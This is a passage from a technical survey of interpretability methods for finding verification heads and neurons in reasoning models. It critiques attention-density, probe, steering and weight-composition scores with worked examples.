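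Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, also measured attention from the final answer, for a practical purpose. They wanted to train models to reason more briefly, and needed a cheap way to tell useful steps from wasted ones. Their score for a step $s$ is

$$S^h_s = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{F}}\sum_{n \in s} A^h_{mn},$$

where $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the step. Dividing by the length removes the advantage of long passages.

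To judge the heads, Nie and colleagues collected correct responses to 300 fairly easy questions and asked three language models to label each step as essential or redundant, keeping only the labels on which all three agreed. They paired every essential step with every redundant step in the same chain. A head's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the essential step has the higher score. Most heads did no better than chance (50%), but the best reached 95% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Nie and colleagues call heads with high ranking accuracy key-focus heads.

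These heads are a poor guide to checking because of how the labels work. Under the instructions given to the labelling models, verifying correct reasoning usually counts as redundant, while a check counts as necessary if it finds an error or adds an essential justification. Since the questions were easy and all the final answers were correct, most checks probably confirmed reasoning that was already right. A head could therefore get a high ranking accuracy by ignoring checks. Consistent with this, the trained models used phrases such as "wait", which often introduce a check, much less frequently.

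The causal test in *ATTNPO* removes reasoning steps rather than heads. On difficult competition problems, deleting the 30% of steps with the highest scores reduced the model's success rate, while deleting the lowest-scoring 30% had little effect. The answer evidently depends on the high-scoring steps, but the test doesn't show what happens when the heads are removed.

Nie and colleagues also used L16H2 as one of three key-focus heads, assuming both papers number heads the same way. Their model is evidently the same 1.5-billion-parameter one. The agreement is encouraging for attention scores, since the two groups used different formulas and data. But both formulas measure attention from the final answer, after the checking is over, so the agreement doesn't show that L16H2 is a verification head.

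### Strong attention with little effect

Density at least starts from a verdict, but it measures only where a head attends, not what its OV circuit writes. A head can therefore rank highly while writing almost nothing that affects the verdict.

An invented example with two heads shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that moving the residual stream along one direction makes "this" more likely than "not". Each head's OV circuit turns the target's vector into an output. The third column gives that output's component along the direction, before scaling by attention.

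| Head | Attention on the target | Output along the verdict direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.15 | 8.0 | 1.20 |

Ranking by density puts head A first, although head B contributes four times as much. If B's attention fell to 0.08, its contribution would be 0.64, still more than twice A's, but the 10% filter would exclude the head.

The table counts only direct contributions. Head A might write something large in another direction that a later layer turns into evidence for the verdict. This is plausible in the CountDown model, where nearly all the candidate heads come well before the layers in which the verdict becomes visible. The size of a head's direct contribution is therefore also an incomplete measure, but unlike density, it depends on what the head writes.

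Heads often attend to tokens that carry no useful information. Many give a large share of their attention to the marker that opens the text, a pattern called an attention sink, which Zhang and colleagues observed in all three of their models. The vector at each position depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the marker's vector is the same for every problem and carries no information about the result or the target.

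Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour well before reasoning models existed. Kadem and Zheng's review begins with early studies that treated attention maps as explanations because they looked sensible. For example, heads linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they referred to. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing strongly attended tokens often changed little, and that removing weakly attended ones sometimes did serious damage.

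Those two results concern which tokens matter, but others in the review concern which heads matter and are more relevant to density. Michel and colleagues found that removing the heads with the highest average attention weights did not always have the largest effect. Voita and colleagues found that heads with strong attention to neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads that attended more weakly to rare words were essential.

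Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by distinguishing an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it describes what the model uses. Suppose a head attends to 28 just before the model judges whether an answer equals 28. It is very plausible that the head is part of the check, but researchers have to intervene on the head to test whether that explanation is faithful.

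*Thought Anchors* measured a sentence's influence in a reasoning model by continuing the chain 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it, then comparing the final answers. Checking sentences had relatively little influence by this measure, although receiver heads attend to them strongly. Across all sentences, attention from receiver heads correlated only weakly with influence on later sentences (0.22 on average). The amount of attention a check receives is therefore a poor estimate of its effect. Checking can still be useful when its measured influence is low, because a check that confirms a correct result has nothing to change.

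The ablation test supplies some of the missing evidence for the CountDown model. Kadem and Zheng describe two criteria for a faithful explanation, which they attribute to Jacovi and Goldberg. Removing the components identified as important should do substantial damage, and removing those identified as unimportant should do little. The eight heads ranked highest by density meet the first criterion as a group, though some of them may be like head A.

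The second criterion would require disabling sets of heads chosen from the 543 that failed the 10% filter. The five random sets of 33 come close to this, since on average about 31 of the heads in such a set failed the filter. But they are unlikely to include all of a particular small group of heads that matter only together. A more thorough test would rank the excluded heads by what they write and disable the highest-ranked ones.

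## Scoring heads with a trained probe

Attention density does not measure what a head writes to the residual stream. A linear probe helps researchers judge this by estimating which changes to the stream favour "this works" over "not". The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and its weights form a direction that separates the activations for one verdict from those for the other. Heads whose weights match that direction are candidates for producing the verdict.

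### Training the CountDown probe

Lee and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, using the residual stream just before the model writes "this" or "not". The probe for layer $\ell$ is a matrix $W^\ell$ with one row per verdict. It turns the activation $x^\ell$ into two probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W^\ell x^\ell).$$

Row $W[0]$ corresponds to "not" and row $W[1]$ to "this". With only two outcomes, the probability of "this" depends on the difference between the rows:

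$$P(\text{this}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(W[1]-W[0])\cdot x}}.$$

The researchers fitted the probes to the 327,680 labelled examples by gradient descent. On 512 held-out examples, accuracy usually stays above 90% after the first few layers.

That figure should be compared with a baseline. In the five-attempt trace with target 28, four of the verdicts are "not", so a probe that always answered "not" would be 80% accurate. The paper doesn't give the proportion of "not" verdicts for the whole dataset. High accuracy in the last layers is unsurprising, because the stream has to contain the verdict by the time the model is about to write it. The accuracy in earlier layers is more informative.

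The labels record the model's written verdict even when it is wrong, so the correct answer that the model miscalculated as 113 would be labeled "not found". These labels suit a search for whatever produces the verdict, but a probe trained on them can't show whether the model has information that contradicts its verdict.

### Adding the probe direction to the activations

If the direction matters to the model, adding it to the activations should change the verdict. This kind of intervention is called steering:

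$$x^\ell \leftarrow x^\ell + \alpha\, w,$$

where $w$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lee and colleagues used $\alpha = 20$ in layers 24 to 36, and they print three examples.

In the first, the target was 46 and the model had reached 52. It wrote "Yes, we got it!" instead of "(not 46)" and submitted the expression as its answer. In the second, it accepted 66 for a target of 68, then submitted an expression containing 32, which was not one of the given numbers. In the third, it wrote "Indeed" after reaching 52 when the target was 74, but soon wrote "No luck" and kept searching.

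The paper reports that steering also works in the other direction, though all three examples steer towards "found". It calls steering a tangential experiment and gives no success rate or comparison with random directions. The steered model stopped using its usual bracket in all three cases. The words closest to $W[1]$ include "Exactly" and "=yes", so steering strongly along it late in the network could produce such words even if the model doesn't normally use this direction to check its answers.

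### Valid-answer and invalid-answer vectors

Lee and colleagues also used the probe to search the feed-forward blocks, where each neuron adds some multiple of its output vector $v$ to the stream. They compared every output vector with the two rows of the same layer's probe by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In each layer, the 50 vectors closest to $W[1]$ are the valid-answer vectors and the 50 closest to $W[0]$ are the invalid-answer vectors. Over 36 layers this gives 3,600 vectors, or 0.9% of the total.

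Comparing a vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it promotes. Some of the words below are translations from Chinese.

| Output vector | Type | Words it promotes | Words its opposite promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 29, neuron 6676 | Valid | yes, exactly, included | neither, not quite |
| Layer 30, neuron 8233 | Valid | correctly, appropriate, accurately | wrong, incorrect, invalid |
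| Layer 26, neuron 744 | Invalid | failed, not enough, can't reach | sufficient, equal, enough |
| Layer 27, neuron 4971 | Invalid | inefficient, inconvenient, disadvantage | successfully, smooth |

Most of the vectors with interpretable words are in the second half of the network. Words for success tend to be in English, and words for failure tend to be in Chinese. The paper notes this correlation but doesn't explain it.

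The opposites are less surprising than they look because each training example pushes the probe's two rows in exactly opposite directions, so the rows tend to become negatives of each other. If they do, negating a vector close to $W[0]$ gives one close to $W[1]$.

Cosine similarity also doesn't measure when a neuron activates. A neuron whose output vector is almost parallel to the probe direction can still contribute little if it rarely activates.

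### What happens when the vectors are zeroed

Lee and colleagues tested the valid-answer vectors by setting them to zero on 300 correct attempts. "This" remained the most likely word on average, and words such as "success" still appeared in the late layers. The probability of "this" fell from 0.98, but the paper gives three different values for where it ended up: 0.70 in the main text, 0.54 in the caption of the main logit-lens chart, and 0.51 in the caption of the appendix version, which also lists "not" at 0.49.

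The choice of value affects the interpretation. If "not" takes all the remaining probability, the odds of "this" fall from 49:1 to about 2.3:1 with the first value and to almost even with the last. The model still favors "this" on average in both cases, but with the last value, zeroing the vectors has removed nearly all of that preference and may have changed the verdict on many individual attempts.

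The full intervention test, which lets the model continue for 100 tokens, zeroed 50 valid-answer vectors in each layer from 18 to 36. The paper reports that these are 0.45% of all output vectors. The exact extent of the intervention is uncertain, because that share matches 50 vectors in all 36 layers, while 50 in each of 19 layers would be 0.24%. Zeroing the vectors disabled verification much less reliably than switching off the attention heads did.

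Zeroing the invalid-answer vectors as well made the intervention more effective. This seems backwards, because removing neurons that promote "incorrect" should make the model more willing to accept an answer. Lee and colleagues explain it by SiLU's small negative output for negative inputs:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose an invalid-answer neuron has a gate input of −1 on a correct attempt. SiLU returns about −0.27 for that input. If the up vector contributes a factor of 2, the neuron adds −0.54 times its output vector to the stream. Because the output vector represents "incorrect", adding a negative multiple of it shifts the stream slightly towards "correct". Zeroing the neuron removes this shift. ReLU returns exactly zero for negative inputs, so under ReLU zeroing the neuron would have no effect here.

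The explanation holds only if the factor from the up vector is positive, since a negative factor would reverse the sign again. Measuring the invalid-answer neurons' activations on correct attempts would settle this. The combined intervention also removes twice as many vectors, and the paper's random baselines cover only attention heads. Zeroing an equal number of random output vectors would show how much of the extra effect comes from the number removed.

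The valid-answer neurons depend on the heads. When Lee and colleagues disabled L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10, the activations of most of the top valid-answer neurons fell to near zero or below. The weight score that selected those three heads is based on this link. But zeroing the neurons does less damage than disabling the heads, so the heads probably also affect the verdict through other neurons or later heads.

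### Comparing a head's weights with the probe

The paper's appendix ranks the previous-token heads by how similar their OV circuits are to the probe vector, then disables them in that order. Reaching a perfect success rate took 17 heads with this ranking, compared with eight when the heads were ranked by attention density.

The appendix does not say how it compares an OV circuit with a probe vector, which is a problem because the first is a matrix and the second is a vector. If $M = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, one option is to measure how strongly the head can write along the probe direction $w$:

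$$s_{\text{write}} = \frac{\|w^\top M\|}{\|w\|\,\|M\|_F},$$

where $\|M\|_F$ is the overall size of the matrix. Another is to replace $w^\top M$ with $Mw$, which measures how strongly the head responds to information that already lies along $w$. A third is to apply $M$ to the vector of a particular token, such as the target, and take the cosine similarity between the result and $w$.

These options can reverse a ranking. Take a stream with only two dimensions and a probe direction $w = (1, 0)$, and suppose that two heads have the circuits

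$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Head A reads the second dimension and writes to the first, while head B reads the first and writes to the second. So $s_{\text{write}}$ is 1 for head A and 0 for head B, and the version with $Mw$ gives the opposite result. Both versions also ignore sign, so they would give a high score to a head that always pushes the stream away from "found".

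Every layer has its own probe, so scoring a head also requires choosing which probe to use. Comparing a layer-17 head with the layer-17 probe tests whether the head writes something that already resembles a verdict. Using the layer-30 probe assumes that the head's output reaches that layer without further processing. Repeating the ranking under each definition would show how much the list depends on these choices.

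### Cognitive heads

Another approach is to train a probe on each head's own output, which avoids comparing a matrix with a vector. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* does this for free-form reasoning. Its first experiment used 500 maths problems and a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The researchers labelled a step "non-linear" if it contained a phrase such as "Wait", "Let me verify", "Alternatively" or "another method", and "linear" otherwise. They sampled 1,000 steps of each type to balance the classes, recorded each head's output at the blank line that ends the step, and trained a probe to predict the label from that output. Probes on some heads exceeded 85% accuracy, while probes on randomly chosen tokens stayed near chance. The researchers call these high-accuracy heads "cognitive heads" and found more of them in the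 deeper layers.

The label combines verification with backtracking and changes of method, so it doesn't isolate verification. The keyword is already in the text when the researchers record the activation. A head that attends to "Wait" and copies something distinctive from it could predict the label very well without helping the model decide to check or carry out the check.

An intervention provides some causal evidence. For each head, the researchers averaged its output over all non-linear steps to get a vector $v$, then changed the output $x$ after each step to

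$$\hat{x} = x - \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should suppress non-linear steps and a negative one should encourage them. In one example, the model took 17 steps without steering, 12 with suppression and 45 with encouragement, and reached the right answer every time. Over 100 problems, the average number of steps changed with $\alpha$ when the researchers steered the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes, but hardly changed when they steered the 7% with the least accurate probes.

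This control does not rule out other explanations. The vector $v$ is an average over non-linear steps, without the average over the other kind of step subtracted, so it includes whatever the head outputs at every blank line. The two groups of heads may also differ in depth and in the size of their outputs. Choosing control heads from the same layers, with vectors of similar length, would test the ranking more directly.

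The study's final recommended steering method uses far more heads, and it worked best with about 38% of them. It removes the component of each head's output that lies along that head's vector. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model used 34% fewer tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and its accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%. Cognitive heads therefore seem to influence how often the model stops to reconsider, but the experiments do not measure whether its checks are correct.

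### Heads that encode correctness and heads that change the answer

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, separate the two properties more explicitly. They asked models to answer maths problems directly, without working, and recorded the output of every head at the last token of the prompt. For each head, they computed the average output for problems the model went on to answer correctly, $\mu_+$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_-$. The head's correctness direction is

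$$\theta = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|}.$$

Such a direction exists for every head, whether or not it has any effect on the answer. To find the heads worth steering, Dutta and colleagues compared the first tokens of correct and incorrect answers. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the frequencies of each first token in the two groups, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the vocabulary, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along $\theta$, the score is

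$$s = \big(W_U^\top (p_+ - p_-)\big) \cdot \big(W_O\, \sigma\, \theta\big).$$

The first bracket is the direction that favours openings typical of correct answers. The second is what the head would add to the stream if its output moved one standard deviation towards "correct". A head scores highly if the two align.

The researchers steered the eight highest-scoring heads in a band of late layers. For comparison, they used the same kind of direction to steer the eight heads in the whole model whose probes best predicted correctness. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of their tests, including the school maths set GSM8K.

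| Model and test | No steering | Heads with the best probes | COMPASS heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |

Steering the heads with the highest probe accuracy improved the model's accuracy in only one of the nine combinations of model and test, Llama on GSM8K, and lowered it in the other eight. Dutta and colleagues take this as confirmation that decodability is a poor way to select heads. These heads can still affect answers, since steering them changed many for the worse. Part of the damage may come from steering too strongly, because the weakest setting they tried for these heads was eight standard deviations.

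Comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layer tests the score more directly. On MATH-500, Llama reached 45.0% accuracy when the selected heads were steered and 41.1% when random heads were steered, compared with 40.8% without steering in this run. Steering the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. These results are in the predicted order, but each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points because there are only 500 problems. The effect of individual heads is clearer on GSM8K, where steering one head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%.

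Steering these heads mainly changes how the answer begins. In the paper's example, correct answers tended to start with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. The steered models started with "To", as in "To find the total", wrote a short derivation and then gave the answer. Steering the selected heads can therefore make a model work through a problem, which is different from checking a result it has already written.

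The COMPASS score is also biased towards heads near the output because it measures only a head's direct effect on the next token. It was near zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the researchers selected heads only from the last layer of Llama and the last two of Qwen3-4B. A head like the CountDown model's L17H14, about halfway through the network, would probably score low even though disabling it along with two other heads changes the verdict.

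### Probing for correct answers in free-form reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed the whole hidden state rather than individual heads. They are a different group from the one that identified reasoning-focus heads. They split chains of thought wherever phrases such as "wait" or "double-check" marked a new line of reasoning. A separate language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the intermediate answer from each part and compared it with the true answer. The probe used the last layer's activation at the end of each part to predict whether that part's answer was correct.

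These labels record whether the model's answer is correct, whereas the CountDown labels record what the model wrote. The researchers tested six reasoning models on three sets of maths problems and one of logic puzzles. The probes could have a hidden layer, but many of the best ones were linear. The researchers scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one; guessing gives 0.5. On the type of problem it was trained on, the best probe scored above 0.9, while the one for a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 0.67 on the logic puzzles.

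For the same Llama model, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on the MATH dataset but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, little better than guessing. The probe may therefore rely partly on features specific to the kind of problem it was trained on.

For the same model, a probe could partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model wrote it. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a line of reasoning and peaked at 79%. These figures are hard to judge on their own because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct. The AUC of 0.84 on completed answers is better evidence, because always guessing "correct" would give 0.5.

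Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model as soon as the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, this saved about 24% of tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't fully use that information. The result supports this conclusion about efficiency, but the model may still use the information when generating the next part of its response. Because the probe takes the whole hidden state as input, the experiment also doesn't show which heads carry the signal.

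### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with its label, while later layers respond only to the directions their weights pick up. Suppose the stream contains a signal $s$, equal to 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, in two separate directions:

$$x = s\,d_1 + s\,d_2 + \text{other information}.$$

If later layers read only $d_2$, a probe that relies on $d_1$ can be perfectly accurate even though removing $d_1$ doesn't change the verdict. The copy along $d_1$ may be a by-product of some other computation, or an earlier layer may have already used it.

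Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) tested this for a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively with "True" or "False", then used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation into a sum of simpler features, drawn from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how well they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in them.

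The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did (0.24 against 0.05). When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap in changed answers was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

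Similarity to the probe was therefore somewhat informative, but a poor guide by itself. Accounting for each feature's activity raised the share of changed answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. This matters for the CountDown rankings, which compare weights with a probe direction and do not account for how strongly the components respond on real attempts.

Usama and Chang (2026) report an even smaller effect in *Convergence Without Understanding*, a study of 16 language models. Removing the directions most predictive of correctness changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of predictions. But their probe, trained on one model and tested on another, was only 66% accurate, and always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing such a weak signal might change little even if the models do use correctness information.

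*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a cleaner case in smaller models that process nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply the brackets were nested, the distance between them and which bracket was opened most recently. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the most recently opened bracket made performance collapse.

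A probe can also miss activations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations for individual objects changed the predicted count, even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the same positions, but changing the activations there no longer affected the prediction.

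The middle-layer result has a close counterpart in CountDown. Suppose the target is 28 and one head always copies it from the prompt. The head's output is the same whether the attempt has produced 28 or 34, so a probe trained on that output can't distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones. The head's weights need not resemble the "found" direction either, because the comparison happens later. A probe-based ranking would put this head near the bottom, even though without the head the model might have no target to compare the result with.

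## Scoring heads by their weights

A head that copies the target number can be essential to the check without writing anything that resembles a verdict. But some later component has to read what the head writes. Researchers can therefore look for heads whose output weights align with the input weights of the later components that matter. They can calculate this alignment without running the model.

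### The composition score

A component's output weights fix the directions in which it can write to the residual stream, and a later component's input weights fix the directions it reads. Elhage and colleagues multiply the two matrices together and call the product "virtual weights", because it acts like a direct connection between layers that may be far apart. If $W_1$ is the matrix of the earlier component and $W_2$ that of the later one, they measure the strength of the connection as

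$$C(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\|W_2 W_1\|_F}{\|W_2\|_F\,\|W_1\|_F},$$

where $\|W\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is now called the composition score. It lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change it.

Take a stream with two dimensions and an earlier component that writes only to the first:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

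A later component scores 1 if it reads only the first dimension, 0 if it reads only the second, and 0.71 if it reads both equally.

Scores in real models are much lower. Two randomly oriented matrices in $n$ dimensions score about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score expected for random matrices of the same shapes and found that most heads in their two-layer model composed less than random matrices would.

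They later corrected their diagram of these scores. Their software had used a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm, which can change when the order of the two matrices changes. The corrected diagram still showed the main connection, but it also showed more composition than the original.

### Testing the score on a known circuit

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried the composition score on GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues had already traced how the heads interact on one task. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One kind of head detects the repeated name, inhibition heads pass this information on, and a mover head then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

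When applied to whole matrices, the score was not reliably higher for heads known to interact than for random heads.

Merullo and colleagues then split each head's matrix with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of simple parts. Each part reads one direction and writes one direction, and a head in GPT-2 Small has 64 of them. Scoring the parts separately made the connections much clearer. One part of the inhibition head L8H6 had a composition score with the mover head L9H9 five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single inhibition head generally weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%, though L7H3 was an exception.

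The mover head's attention depended more on smaller parts of the matrices than on the largest ones. With the inhibition heads intact, its attention to the correct name was 0.7 higher than its attention to the repeated one. Keeping only the relevant high-scoring parts preserved a difference of about 0.3, while keeping only the largest part of each head left 0.04. A head can evidently communicate through a small part of its weights, and a norm over the whole matrix can hide this.

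Even the improved method found no part that stood out in the connection between a head that attends to the preceding token and an induction head. Merullo and colleagues could recover much of the name circuit from the weights, but they started from a part of an inhibition head they had already identified.

### From heads to valid-answer neurons

Lee and colleagues adapted the idea to connect attention heads with feed-forward neurons. Most of their candidate heads come earlier in the network than the interpretable valid-answer neurons, so they hypothesised that the heads activate these neurons. They then scored each head by how strongly its weights would activate them.

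The score follows the path from the head to the neuron. Write $M = W_O W_V$ for the head's OV circuit, and $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the gate and up vectors of neuron $i$. If the head gives all its attention to a token with vector $x$, it adds $Mx$ to the stream. Taken alone, this output would give the neuron an activation of

$$\sigma(g_i^\top M x)\,(u_i^\top M x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the SiLU curve. To get a score that depends only on weights, Lee and colleagues drop $x$. What remains is two lists of numbers, $g_i^\top M$ and $u_i^\top M$, each with one entry per dimension of the stream. They apply $\sigma$ to the first, multiply by the second, and average over $N$ valid-answer neurons:

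$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(g_i^\top M_h)\cdot(u_i^\top M_h).$$

This is Equation 8 in the paper's second version. The paper calls $W_O W_V$ a vector, but it is a matrix. The natural reading of the formula is that $\sigma$ applies to each entry separately and the dot is a dot product.

On that reading, dropping $x$ amounts to replacing it with a set of artificial vectors, each 1 in one dimension and 0 everywhere else, unlike any real token's vector. Entry $k$ of $g_i^\top M$ is what the gate receives when the attended token's vector has its 1 in dimension $k$. For each neuron, the score sums the activations that these vectors would cause separately.

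The score also doesn't divide by norms, as the composition score does, so heads and neurons with large weights count for more. This is reasonable for heads, since a head with larger output weights writes more.

### A worked example

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and there is one valid-answer neuron, with gate vector $g = (1, 0)$ and up vector $u = (1, 1)$. One head doubles its input, so $M = 2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Another doubles its input and reverses the sign, so $M = -2I$.

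| OV circuit | $g^\top M$ | After SiLU | $u^\top M$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2I$ | (2, 0) | (1.76, 0) | (2, 2) | 3.52 |
| $-2I$ | (−2, 0) | (−0.24, 0) | (−2, −2) | 0.48 |

The second head always writes the exact opposite of the first, but its score is also positive because its gate and up values are both negative, which makes their product positive.

A real neuron would respond the same way if the head's output were its only input. In practice, other components have already written to the stream. Suppose they have brought it to (2, 0), where the neuron's activation is 3.52, and both heads attend to a token with vector (1, 0). The first head adds (2, 0) and raises the activation to 15.7. The second adds (−2, 0) and reduces it to zero, so a head with a positive score can switch a valid-answer neuron off.

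The difference between the two scores depends on the size of the weights. SiLU can be written as

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z}{2}\tanh\frac{z}{2},$$

which splits a neuron's term in the score into two parts. The first part, $\tfrac12 (g^\top M)\cdot(u^\top M)$, is the same for a head and its opposite. In the example it equals 2, and the second part adds or subtracts 1.52. If the circuits were $0.1I$ and $-0.1I$ instead, the scores would be 0.00525 and 0.00475. The entries are probably small in a real model, where each vector spreads over many dimensions. In that case the score says a good deal about whether a head can reach both the gate and the up vector, and very little about whether it pushes the neuron up or down.

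Another problem with the second part is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, doesn't change the model's behaviour. The simplest case is reversing every axis. This turns $g$ into $(-1, 0)$ and $u$ into $(-1, -1)$ but leaves both heads' circuits unchanged, since each circuit reads and writes reversed vectors. The model would produce the same text, but the first head would now score 0.48 and the second 3.52.

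The composition score doesn't change under such rotations. The forum post *formalizing composition* sets a similar requirement for measures of this kind. When several parts of a matrix have the same singular value, the choice of basis for them should not affect the result.

The same symmetry affects how Lee and colleagues describe the model's verified state. They call the set of stream vectors that give a neuron a positive activation its receptive field, and propose that the overlap of the valid-answer neurons' receptive fields is a region for self-verification. SiLU preserves the sign of its input, so a neuron's activation is positive when $g \cdot x$ and $u \cdot x$ have the same sign. If $x$ is in the region, $-x$ is too. Being in the region is therefore not enough to show that the model has found a match, and the strength of the activations matters as well.

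### The number of neurons

$N$ is the number of valid-answer neurons in the average. The paper's main result uses 200, and its appendix also tries 50, 100 and 300. The paper doesn't explain how it chooses which $N$ of the 1,800 valid-answer vectors across all layers to use. The obvious choice would be those most similar to the probe. In that case, increasing $N$ would make the score less sensitive to the peculiarities of a few neurons, but would also add neurons that point less clearly towards "found".

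Changing $N$ can reorder the heads without any change to the model. Suppose head A scores 4 on the first neuron and 0 on the next two, while head B scores 1.5 on all three. Head A ranks higher with $N = 1$, by 4 to 1.5, but head B ranks higher with $N = 3$, because its average is 1.5 and head A's is 1.33.

Lee and colleagues report that the results for a larger model stopped changing after 200 vectors. For the CountDown model, however, going from 200 to 300 vectors lengthens the list from three heads to 12. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they chose 200 before they saw the lists. If they chose it afterwards, the three heads are the shortest result from four attempts. That would make the small number less remarkable, but it would not weaken the finding that disabling those heads disables verification.

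The formula also averages over the same neurons for every head, including neurons the head cannot affect. A head can affect feed-forward neurons only in its own layer and later layers. If the $N$ neurons include some from layers 18 to 30, the score for the candidate head in layer 31 includes connections that can't exist.

### Ranking by the mean gate and up weights

The appendix also describes a simpler rule. Lee and colleagues average the gate and up vectors of the $N$ neurons into a single vector,

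$$m = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i + u_i),$$

and sort the heads by how similar their OV circuits are to $m$. As with the probe ranking, the paper doesn't define the similarity between a matrix and a vector.

Averaging loses information when the neurons read from different directions. Suppose one neuron has $g = u = (1, 0)$ and another has $g = u = (-1, 0.2)$. Both read mainly from the first dimension, but with opposite signs, so their mean, $(0, 0.1)$, lies entirely along the second.

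| Head's output | Similarity to the mean | Average activation of the two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2.00 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0.05 |

The mean rule ranks the second head higher, although the first activates the neurons about 40 times as strongly. The neuron-by-neuron score avoids this cancellation because it calculates each activation before averaging.

The mean rule also treats gate and up vectors as interchangeable. A neuron multiplies the signals it receives through these two vectors, so a head that reaches only one of them produces no activation by itself, even though it can still be quite similar to the mean.

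### What the weights leave out

Neither rule accounts for what the head reads on a real attempt. The stream vector at the target may use only a few of the directions that the OV circuit can transmit. For a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues include a token's embedding in the product, which gives the effect on a neuron of attending to that token. For the CountDown model, the better input would be the actual layer-17 vectors at the target, averaged over many puzzles.

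Attention affects the scoring only through the 10% filter. A head that gives the target 12% of its attention is scored the same way as one that gives it 60%, although the second would write five times as much if their weights and inputs were the same.

The model also rescales the stream before every block, which changes how much of a head's output reaches a neuron. Elhage and colleagues explain that most of this operation is fixed and can be folded into the neighbouring weights, leaving only a scaling factor that varies with the input. The score as printed includes neither the fixed part nor the scaling factor. Because SiLU is curved, the scale can change the ratio between two heads' scores as well as the overall size of the activations. In the worked example, this ratio falls from 7.4 to 1.1 when the weights shrink from 2 to 0.1.

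Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores the normalisation and feed-forward blocks between a head and a neuron, as well as interactions among heads. A head in layer 17 may affect a neuron in layer 30 mainly through a component in layer 22 that transforms its output, but the score counts only the direct route. A component between the two can also erase the head's output before it reaches the neuron.

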